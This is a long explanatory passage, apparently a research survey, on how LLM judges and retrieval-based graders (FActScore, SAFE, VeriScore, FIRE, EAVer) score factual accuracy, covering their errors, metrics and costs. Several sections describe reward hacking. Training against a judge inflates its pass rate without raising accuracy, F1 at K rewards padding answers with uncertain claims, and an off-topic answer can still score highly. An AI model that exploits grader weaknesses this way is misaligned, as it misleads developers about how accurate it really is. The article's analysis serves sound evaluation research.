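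Similar errors appeared without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each coding problem and let a judge pick its favourite. With only one program, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. More candidates gave the judge more chances to pick a program that looked correct but failed.

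The effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. Zhou had also deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a rigid format without working through the problem. Models that were allowed to reason got 76% to 88% of the answers right before training, and the gap was much smaller, around 0.1.

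Zhou explains this pattern with a simple bound. The judge's pass rate depends on how it treats correct and wrong answers:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Take an accuracy of 20%, and suppose the judge accepts 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, close to the figures from one run. The pass rate is 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.92. It cannot exceed 1, so:

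pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The bound follows from arithmetic alone, since a judge can wrongly approve only wrong answers. Training came close to the bound, which is more informative. In the main experiment, accuracy before training was about 0.21, so the gap could be at most 0.79, and it reached 0.74.

Zhou also tried TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions, and found no such inflation. The pass rate was slightly below the true rate. This does not show that factual questions are safe, because the model already answered 89% of them truthfully, so the pass rate could exceed the true rate by at most 0.11. With the 16% factual precision that ChatGPT had on Min and colleagues' most obscure people, the gap could reach 0.84. Zhou did not train a model on questions like those. Developers have seen hallucination increase in at least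 one training run that used a judge without sources, but Zhou's mathematics results alone do not show how large the effect would be for obscure facts.

### When the judge answers first

Zhou did find a remedy for the mathematics problems. The judge could solve most of them correctly but tended to accept whatever answer it saw. When told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the model's answer was visible throughout.

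This works because a judge that accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it reaches its own answer independently, then:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Accuracy here refers to the problems that the model got wrong. Zhou puts the limit at about 7% for Qwen3-4B, which solved 93% of the problems on its own. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and its verdict served as the reward, it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the test. This remedy stopped the scores from inflating, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

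The method gives no such protection when the judge does not know the answer. Suppose the question is how much the Bergen harbour office fined Thorsnes, and the correct answer is four kroner. A judge without sources has to guess, and might write "five kroner" 50% of the time, "ten kroner" 30% of the time and "four kroner" 20% of the time. A model that answers five kroner then passes half the time, while a model that gives the correct answer passes only a fifth of the time. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to give the judge's most common guess. The bound still holds, but it offers very little protection, because a judge with an accuracy of 20% may accept up to 80% of wrong answers.

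If the judge's guesses were spread over hundreds of amounts, it would reject almost every answer, including the correct one. It would accept few false claims, but the reward would barely differ between a writer that knew the answer and one that invented it. A more likely problem is that the writer and the judge make similar guesses, especially if they are the same model or learned from similar text. Zhou acknowledges that closely related errors would weaken the protection. Zhou also acknowledges that the method needs a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that a program can match exactly. A biography with 35 claims has no single answer to match.

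In the coding experiment, with 16 candidates to choose from, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. For a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, answering first increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same dependence on knowledge in a test with human experts. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. The researchers then gave judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measured the judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In some tests the judge also received a reference answer, written either by an expert or by the judge itself.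 The figures below are for GPT-4o.

| Reference answer given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by an expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's own answer improved its judging when that answer was right and worsened it when the answer was wrong. This setup differs slightly from Zhou's method, because the judge did not have to require an exact match and many questions called for calculation rather than an obscure fact. But it shows the same weakness, and a developer usually cannot tell in advance which questions the judge will get wrong.

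Giving the judge an expert's answer raised agreement on the questions it had got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people also helped. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, averaged over five judges that marked answers one at a time or in pairs, agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a verified GPT-4o reference, and 0.69 with an expert's reference. A deliberately wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. A bad reference can therefore be worse than none, and such references occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

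## How retrieval-based graders score a long answer

Reference answers help with short questions, but a biography has no single correct version, so a judge of long answers has to look for evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that run their own checks, such as retrieving a document, on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But the benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers, and a search may not help much with that.

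A retrieval-based grader checks an answer claim by claim. It splits the text into claims, rewrites them where necessary so that each makes sense alone, searches for evidence, decides whether the evidence supports each claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. FActScore did this in 2023 with Wikipedia as its only source. SAFE, from 2024, used Google instead. VeriScore, also from 2024, restricted the check to claims that it deems verifiable. To see where they differ, take an invented continuation of the Thorsnes biography:

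In 1903 Edda Thorsnes patented a folding herring crate that had many uses in the fish trade. It won a silver medal at the Bergen fisheries fair two years later. Her brother Nils ran the workshop until 1911.

### Splitting the paragraph

A language model does the splitting, guided by examples in its prompt. With FActScore's method, the result might look like this:

1. Edda Thorsnes patented a folding herring crate.
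2. The patent dates from 1903.
3. It won a silver medal.
4. The medal was from the Bergen fisheries fair.
5. The medal came two years later.
6. She had a brother called Nils.
7. Nils ran the workshop.
8. He ran it until 1911.
9. The crate was the Swiss Army knife of the fish trade.

VeriScore would drop the ninth claim, because no source could confirm a figure of speech. It also keeps an event together with the details that identify it, so it might produce only four claims: that Thorsnes patented a folding herring crate in 1903, that the crate won a silver medal at the Bergen fisheries fair in 1905, that Nils was her brother, and that Nils ran her workshop until 1911.

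Song and colleagues designed VeriScore this way because some statements lose their meaning when a grader splits them. One of their examples is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting too finely can also count one fact several times. SAFE extracted from a single passage the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

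Song and colleagues showed three people the claims that SAFE and VeriScore had extracted from 120 texts. In 360 ratings, the raters preferred SAFE's list 26 times. However, the test favoured VeriScore, because raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers also left out SAFE's step for discarding claims not worth checking.

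Both did worse in later tests. Zheng and colleagues compared the graders' lists with the human lists in FaStFact-Bench, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both missing and surplus claims. SAFE scored 57, VeriScore 47 and FActScore 31. In the individual cases they examined, the graders tended to split answers too finely or repeat claims. The lists also vary from run to run. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

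### Making each claim stand alone

The fifth claim on the list, "The medal came two years later", can't be checked by itself because it doesn't specify which medal, or later than what. FActScore does not add the missing context to such claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which a checker cannot assess without knowing the film.

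SAFE adds a step in which a model rewrites each claim to include the missing context. VeriScore does this during extraction. It gives the model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the text answers one.

Both methods can introduce errors that the writer did not make. A model might turn "Nils" into "Nils Thorsnes", although the paragraph doesn't give his surname, and then find nothing about a man of that name. If it miscalculates "two years later" as 1904, the grader will mark the answer wrong for a date the answer never gave.

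A claim that makes sense alone may still have nothing to do with the question. SAFE has a relevance check to remove such claims, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed verifiable ones. Zhao and colleagues, who were testing GPT-4o, left the check out of their grader because they had seen no completely irrelevant statements in the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, along with five versions trained to be more factual, and found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers.

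One of these trained models was asked to write a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reward for factual accuracy, because the web supports nearly everything in it. VeriScore has no relevance check either. When the researchers had a language model remove irrelevant claims before scoring, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests. The true drop is probably smaller, since human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the removals they examined.

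### Finding evidence

To check the claim about the medal, VeriScore would enter the whole claim into Google and keep the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. SAFE has a model write the queries, up to five for each claim. FActScore searches only the subject's Wikipedia article, so it cannot check a biography of Thorsnes unless she has a Wikipedia article.

Any of these searches can fail to find the evidence needed. The results might describe a different Edda Thorsnes, or the snippet might stop just before the sentence about the medal. Long, complex claims make poor queries, and vague ones don't give enough detail to search for. Song and colleagues cite a claim that *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* published a systematic review on sex differences in 2019, which doesn't identify the review. In their test, the first search result helped confirm or refute the claim about 36% of the time,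 and the tenth only 13% of the time.

More searching does not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues built a grader, BAFE, that searches Wikipedia first and makes one Google query if that fails. Its verdicts matched human judgments more often than SAFE's did with five queries. SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and the researchers suspect that the extra text sometimes distracted the model giving the verdict.

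The choice of source can change the score more than the choice of model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked one set of biographies against web results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about 20 points lower for every model that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers searched the articles by matching keywords against 25-word passages. A full reading might have found more support.

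### Giving a verdict

In the last step before scoring, a language model checks whether the evidence supports each claim. VeriScore requires support for every part of a claim. If the fair's records show a silver medal in 1906, the whole claim about a medal in 1905 fails. FActScore uses shorter claims, so only the one giving the date would fail.

Suppose the evidence confirms everything in the paragraph about Thorsnes except three points: it dates the medal to 1906, and it contains nothing about when Nils left the workshop or about Swiss Army knives. FActScore's method counts six of nine claims as supported, or 67%. VeriScore's counts two of four, or 50%. The scores differ even though both graders assessed the same paragraph and evidence correctly, so their scores are not comparable.

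| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, followed by a relevance check | Only those it deems verifiable |
| Missing context | Not restored | Restored by rewriting | Restored during extraction |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia article | Google, up to five queries per claim | Google, one query per claim |
| Main score | Precision | F1 at K | F1 at K |

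The model can also misread good evidence. Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a page mentioning both years can easily mislead a checker about the year of the award. They collected 794 cases in which their own checker gave the wrong verdict despite having found enough evidence for the right one, so better search alone would not fix every error. The checker accepted unsupported claims in 405 of these cases and rejected supported ones in 389. The researchers picked out these cases to train the checker further, so the counts don't measure how often such mistakes occur.

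### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Since a short answer with one safe claim can have a factual precision of 100%, SAFE introduced a score that also rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims, and VeriScore adopted it. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of extracted claims, and K the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

precision = S ÷ T

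recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. If no claim has support, F1 is 0.

For the paragraph about Thorsnes, S is 6 and T is 9. If K is 12, recall is 6/12, or 0.50, and F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ 1.17 = 0.57. The table shows how the scores change if the writer adds more claims, half of which are supported.

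| Answer | Supported | Extracted | Precision | Recall at 12 | F1 at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| With 6 more claims | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| With 12 more claims | 12 | 21 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| With 36 more claims | 24 | 45 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Each added claim lowers precision, but F1 rises until the answer has 12 supported claims because the gain in recall outweighs the loss of precision. After that, F1 falls. This measure gives a biographer a questionable incentive to add claims that are only 50% likely to have support until the answer reaches K supported claims.

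The result also depends heavily on K. The original paragraph would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.80 with a K of 6, but its F1 would fall to 0.36 with a K of 24.

Nobody knows the right value of K, because that would require a list of everything a good answer should contain. Min and colleagues left recall out of FActScore. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, using the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they were comparing. This makes a model's score depend on which other models are being compared. The median also includes unsupported claims, so a group of models that make many inaccurate claims would raise K for every model.

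*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that K for biographies ranged from 5 to 29 depending on which models were compared, and that the F1 of one model's unchanged answers ranged from 0.44 to 0.33. Adding a single model to the pool would have raised K from 20 to 23, enough to make the study's only meaningful improvement statistically insignificant.

For this reason, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. It argues that the median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer could contain, and that recall can exceed 1. VeriScore's formula caps recall at 1, but this ignores every supported claim beyond K. Reporting two numbers avoids an arbitrary K, but readers must then decide whether an answer with 30 supported claims and 60% precision is better than one with 15 and 80%.

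A grader also needs a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. FActScore leaves out answers in which the model declines to respond, while *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gave answers with no claims a precision of 0. One of its models, trained with a method called FAITH, mostly replied in a word or two. On general requests, that model's precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as 0, and 78% with those answers left out.

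### Why longer answers are less precise

In the example, precision fell because the added claims were less reliable than the original ones, and the same happens with real models. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% between 100 and 500 words.

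Researchers tested three explanations. The first was that an early mistake leads to later ones. They changed a fact in the opening sentence, for instance moving Harrison Ford's birth from 1942 to 1943, and had the model continue. The precision of the second sentence fell only slightly, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across everything after the opening sentence rose marginally.

The evidence supported the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved on to others. A model might reliably recall where Thorsnes was born and what she invented, but have to guess at the medals. Length itself did not seem to cause the drop, since new passages were about equally accurate however much text came before them.

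Some of the decline in precision may come from the grader. Obscure details are harder to find online, so a grader will probably reject more true claims towards the end of a long answer. Zhao and colleagues measured precision with BAFE but do not report BAFE's error rate separately for early and late claims.

Comparing models on precision alone favors the one that writes less. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the FAITH model had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model. But its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model, and its F1 was about 0.04.

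### Do graders agree with people?

In Min and colleagues' study, two freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which of three systems had written the biography. The researchers reviewed 30 claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported and found that three were mislabelled.

The automatic version of FActScore had an error rate of less than 2%, but this figure describes the score for a whole system, where mistakes on individual claims can cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. A grader that rejects 15 of the supported claims and accepts 15 of the unsupported ones will still produce the correct precision of 60%, although 30 of its verdicts are wrong.

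Zhao and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts on 786 individual claims from biographies with the majority verdict of three people who had full access to the internet. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. FActScore was at a disadvantage because it was built to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the human checkers could use any source. The comparison is still fair for a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. BAFE was the researchers' own grader, so an independent test would be more convincing.

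To validate VeriScore, Song and colleagues used the 320 claims that people had compared with search results. Three annotators all labelled the same 50 claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. The rest received the majority label, or "inconclusive" if there was no majority. One person checked each of the other 270 claims. The researchers then compared several language models' labels with the human ones, and GPT-4o's matched best. They also pointed out that SAFE had been tested only on biographies from the FActScore data, which gives little evidence of how well it performs on other subjects.

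The scores in the original papers, such as 58% for ChatGPT, are for models that developers have since replaced. The graders are still in use, but with newer models inside them. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. More recent tests are therefore a better guide to how far the graders can be trusted.

On FaStFact-Bench, FActScore scored 65 out of 100, SAFE 62 and VeriScore 61 on Zheng and colleagues' overall measure, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally. SAFE no longer had the clear lead over FActScore that it had in the earlier test, although FActScore's result is based on relatively few claims.

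*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a more favourable result for VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and it agreed with their consensus on 84%. The task was hard even for the researchers, who agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims and decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

VeriScore's mistakes mostly went in one direction. Where the two researchers agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This can distort a score considerably. VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35%. If those error rates apply, the corrected figure is:

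0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a small sample that also covered other types of answer. But it suggests that a model with a reported precision of 35% could be right more than half the time.

The two 2026 tests found very different rates at which VeriScore accepts unsupported claims. Based on the audit's results, for every 100 claims VeriScore accepted and 100 it rejected, 3 acceptances would be wrong and 65 rejections correct, which gives a false support rate of about 3/68, or 4%. Zheng and colleagues measured 50% to 55%. The audit's figure leaves out claims on which the two researchers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest, and the tests used different answers and labels. It isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap.

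*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) gives a third estimate, which lies between the other two. It compared GPT-5.1's verdicts with human labels on 200 claims from the FActScore data. GPT-5.1 read the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article and the five passages closest to the claim. It disagreed with the human label 37 times. A second review found that the human label was wrong in 7 of these cases, which leaves an agreement rate of 85%. Even so, the paper estimates that its automatic labels miss about one in three unsupported claims. Because estimates range from 4% to 55%, a developer can't rely on a published error rate and would have to measure the grader's errors on the kind of answers it will score.

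### Judges that override the reference

A grader may have the right evidence and ignore it because it conflicts with what the underlying model learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short questions by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one and asking a judge model to mark answers against it. If the reference for a question about a footballer changed from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Paris", the judge was supposed to accept "Paris" and reject "Buffon".

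They ran 13 judges on four collections of questions. The false reference was sometimes of the same type as the original, such as another person, and sometimes of a different type. The table gives accuracy on NQ-Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped, same type | Original reference | Swapped, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 59% | 89% | 40% |
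| Qwen3-30B | 99% | 70% | 95% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99% | 92% | 93% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 96% | 89% | 77% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test, and one that ignored the swapped reference and graded against the real answer would score 0%. GPT-4o scored 40%, so it often graded by what it had learned in training instead of by the reference. The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

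Lee and colleagues confirmed this explanation using questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. When they replaced the reference with the judge's answer, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Judges seem to override a reference mainly when they strongly favor a different answer.

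Telling GPT-4o more explicitly to follow the reference reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. Asking it to reason step by step made things worse in seven of eight comparisons, because the extra reasoning gave it more chances to return to its own answer. Yet the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. GPT-5 lost 12 points in its worst case and less than 7 in the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. That holds for model size within a family, but GPT-5's results suggest that newer models are considerably less prone to it.

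The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues shows the opposite risk, that a judge will trust a bad reference. Judges given a deliberately wrong reference agreed less with experts, so they must have followed it at least some of the time. A judge can evidently make this mistake on one question and still dismiss a good reference on another.

Lee and colleagues caution that their results cover question answering and do not establish the same failure in fact-checking. But a grader that reads search results faces a similar conflict. A developer could test for this failure by deleting the passage that settles a claim and asking for the verdict again. If the model still answers "supported", it is relying on memory. This is unlikely with Edda Thorsnes's crate, because the model has little in memory about it. The risk is greater with a famous person about whom many people repeat the same mistake.

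### Reference answers for search questions

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's public set of four factuality tests, which cover questions about images, questions that a model must answer from memory, questions that call for a web search, and requests based on a supplied document.

In the search test, the model being tested does all the searching. Each of the 1,884 questions has a short reference answer. For one question, the model must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which is *Grave of the Vampire*. It has to find out who created the series, what films he wrote and when each came out. All models use the same search engine, so none has the advantage of a better one. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compares the model's response with the reference answer, without searching, and marks it as correct, incorrect or not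 attempted.

The developers do the laborious checking when they write the test. Three people used Google to check each question and its answer. A question stayed in the test only if all three found the answer correct, saw no other possible answer, and did not expect the answer to change within five years. The judge then doesn't need to write queries or weigh conflicting sources, and the checking doesn't have to be repeated for each model that takes the test.

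The judge can still make the kind of mistake that Lee and colleagues found. The developers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. If a related model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash has learned an answer to one of the remaining questions, that answer is probably wrong and will conflict with the reference. Many of the questions concern obscure subjects, though, so the model should rarely be confident in such an answer.

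For the questions about images, Cheng and colleagues also measure recall in a more principled way. People wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and the judge checks whether the response includes them. If a user asks what a locomotive is and when it was introduced, a response that identifies it correctly but gives the wrong year covers one of two essential facts. The denominator is 2 because a person decided what the answer needed, so it doesn't depend on how much other models wrote.

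The judge gives a separate verdict on whether the response contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. Compared with human labels, it scored 72 out of 100 for coverage and 78 for contradictions, again with both outcomes weighted equally. When it reported a contradiction, people agreed 63% of the time. These scores are no better than those of many graders that search, which suggests that checking a long response against a set of facts is difficult even when the judge is given the facts.

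## What automatic checking costs and how to reduce it

A retrieval-based grader replaces hours of human work with computer time, but it still has to search for evidence and run a language model for almost every claim. This matters little in a test with a few hundred answers. But a developer who uses the scores as a reward needs them for thousands of answers, and training has to wait for the scores.

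### The price of one answer

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, measured what VeriScore needs to check a typical answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore calls a model once per sentence to extract the claims, then runs a Google search and calls a model again for each claim to reach a verdict. These 60 model calls and searches take about 100 seconds, with four fifths of that time spent running the models. The searches cost 1.7 cents per answer, at 75 cents per thousand searches.

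SAFE needs more calls, up to 13 for a single claim by Zheng and colleagues' count: two to make the claim stand alone and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search, and one to give the verdict. The nine claims in the paragraph about Edda Thorsnes's herring crate could therefore take 117 calls, including 45 searches.

SAFE is still much cheaper than paying people to check claims. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) call it cost-effective compared with human annotation. Running it on 559 claims cost them $3.36 with GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and $9.27 with GPT-4o. For a biography with 35 claims, that comes to $0.21 or $0.58. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for a human check of such a biography, 7 to 19 times as much. The comparison is rough because the studies used different claims and SAFE's price leaves out the cost of splitting the answer into claims.

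Zheng and colleagues counted the searches that several graders made per answer. The table also shows what those searches would cost for 16,000 answers at Rajendhran and colleagues' price, and each grader's overall score out of 100.

| Grader | Searches per answer | Searches for 16,000 answers | Score, VeriFastScore data | Score, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | $1,283 | 63 | 62 |
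| FIRE | 38 | $452 | 63 | 69 |
| FActScore | 36 | $431 | 65 | 65 |
| VeriScore | 19 | $230 | 63 | 61 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | $187 | 71 | 65 |
| EAVer | 3 | $38 | 73 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | $0 | 65 | 72 |

SAFE searched the most, and its scores were among the lowest. EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' own checker, searched the least of the graders that use search, and it scored highest. But the table leaves out the cost of running the models, which can exceed the cost of searching. When Xie and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4o, the model calls cost twice as much as the searches.

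### Running steps in parallel

Suppose a training run needs scores for 16,000 answers, such as four answers to each of 4,000 questions. Paying people $4 an answer would cost $64,000. An automatic grader that takes two minutes per answer and grades them one at a time would need about 22 days. At five seconds per answer, it would need about 22 hours.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports cutting VeriScore's running time from about two minutes to less than five seconds. The original program spends much of its time waiting because it processes most of its steps in sequence. The faster version sends all the sentences to the model in one batch, starts all the searches without waiting for earlier ones to return, and then sends all the claims for verdicts together. The three stages still run in order, because each search needs a claim to look up and the verdicts depend on the evidence found.

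With this approach, the grader still searches for every claim, so no evidence is lost, but the number of searches stays the same. It also needs enough hardware to handle the requests at once. The researchers ran a pool of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large open model. A developer with enough machines could also grade many answers at the same time. A hundred copies of the two-minute grader would finish the 16,000 answers in a little over five hours, with the same total number of calls.

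The researchers used the fast version only during training and the original VeriScore for the final test. This kept their results comparable with earlier work and gave them some evidence that the model had not merely adapted to the grader used in training.

### Extracting and verifying in one call

VeriFastScore needs fewer searches and model calls. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, puts all the results into one prompt with the answer, and has a model list the claims with their verdicts. A typical answer takes one model call instead of 37 and 14 searches instead of 23, which lowers the cost of searching from 1.7 cents to 1.05.

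Rajendhran and colleagues report that this made grading 6.6 times as fast. But their average times were about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, a factor of only 4.5. They may have averaged the speed-ups of individual answers, which would give a different figure.

The disadvantage is that VeriFastScore searches for sentences without first adding the context they need. In the Thorsnes paragraph, it would search Google for "It won a silver medal at the Bergen fisheries fair two years later", which doesn't identify "it" as a folding herring crate. VeriScore would add the missing context before searching. VeriFastScore relies on searches for the other sentences to find the right pages, and its model then has to find the relevant lines among about 186 snippets.

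That task was too hard for GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on VeriScore's output to create VeriFastScore, which raised the correlation to 0.80. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, disagreed on about 18%, and missed 15%. When both graders ranked 12 language models by factual accuracy, their scores had a correlation of 0.94. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to comparing models than to judging one answer.

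The first author also reviewed 401 of the grader's claims by hand and judged 8.5% of the verdicts wrong. Three quarters of these errors were claims that the grader wrongly marked as supported. The grader also missed claims in 29% of the 21 answers reviewed, and in half of the answers with missed claims, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. A model trained with this grader as its reward could make more errors without penalty early in an answer than at the end.

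Rajendhran and colleagues tried to save even more by training a model to produce the score directly, without listing claims. It was right for only 45% of new answers, so they abandoned it. They consider even the working version poorly suited to training that needs rapid feedback.

### Searching only when in doubt

FIRE reduces searches by letting the model either give a verdict on a claim or write a search query. After each search, FIRE adds the results to the model's evidence and gives it the same choice again. The model might confirm without searching that Bergen is a port, but search for the crate patent, read the results and search again under a different name. FIRE requires a verdict after a fixed number of searches, or earlier if consecutive queries or results are nearly identical.

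Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with SAFE on 559 claims, of which 183 were false. The last two columns combine the rates they report for three sets of claims.

| Grader | Model | Total cost | Hours | False claims rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $9.27 | 4.6 | 65% | 86% |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.95 | 1.3 | 62% | 87% |
| FIRE, no search | GPT-4o | $1.70 | 1.0 | 57% | 88% |
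| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $3.36 | 4.3 | 60% | 80% |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.34 | 1.3 | 54% | 87% |
| FIRE, no search | GPT-4o-mini | $0.11 | 1.3 | 44% | 86% |

With the cheaper model, FIRE cost a tenth as much as SAFE. It judged slightly more claims correctly overall, but accepted more false ones. A developer who worries more about accepting false claims than rejecting true ones might therefore prefer SAFE despite its price. On another set of claims, Xie and colleagues also tried making FIRE search at least once per claim. This nearly doubled search costs and raised the share of false claims that FIRE rejected from 74% to 78%, but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 84% to 81%.

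A more expensive model helped little on that set. OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of its most advanced models, rejected 75% of the false claims and cost $146 to run, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 74% and cost 19 cents.

How much FIRE saves depends on how often its model is confident. It spent about a fifteenth as much as SAFE on searches with GPT-4o-mini and about a fifth as much with GPT-4o. In Zheng and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1, it made about a third as many searches as SAFE. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that two of their three datasets may consist largely of common knowledge, which a model can often check without searching. Claims about someone like Thorsnes should lead to more searches, provided the model's confidence is low when it lacks information about her.

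### Searching once for several claims

FIRE still handles each claim separately, so it may look up the same person repeatedly. EAVer avoids this by grouping related claims, as described earlier. After each search, it also writes a one-line summary of the evidence, which stays in the model's context for later claims. For the Thorsnes paragraph, EAVer might search once for the inventor and her crate and once for her brother Nils.

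Zheng and colleagues tested the system on FaStFact-Bench with one part removed at a time. The full system made 4.1 searches per answer. It made 5.7 without the summaries, 6.4 without grouping, and 7.7 when it could no longer skip searches for high-confidence claims. Each removal also lowered the overall score by about two points, so in this test the parts reduced searches without reducing accuracy.

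They may still do so on other material. EAVer's prompt calls for one search per group, and a single query about Thorsnes's family might not find when Nils left the workshop. EAVer's confidence is also an imperfect guide to when it needs evidence. On the VeriFastScore data, it correctly judged 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, which lead to broad queries and easily misread results, whereas obscure names make searches more precise.

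EAVer also needs training before it can save anything. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 1,447 demonstrations for it from claims that already had labels. The checker's prompt includes a rough count of the claims in the answer, which a developer would have to estimate for new material.

### Judge, retrieve or abstain

FIRE and EAVer rely on the model's own report of when it is confident, and neither guarantees a particular error rate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set the confidence thresholds using questions with known answers and allow the judge to give no verdict. They tested the method on short factual questions.

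The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. Its uncertainty depends on p, the probability it gives to the word "True":

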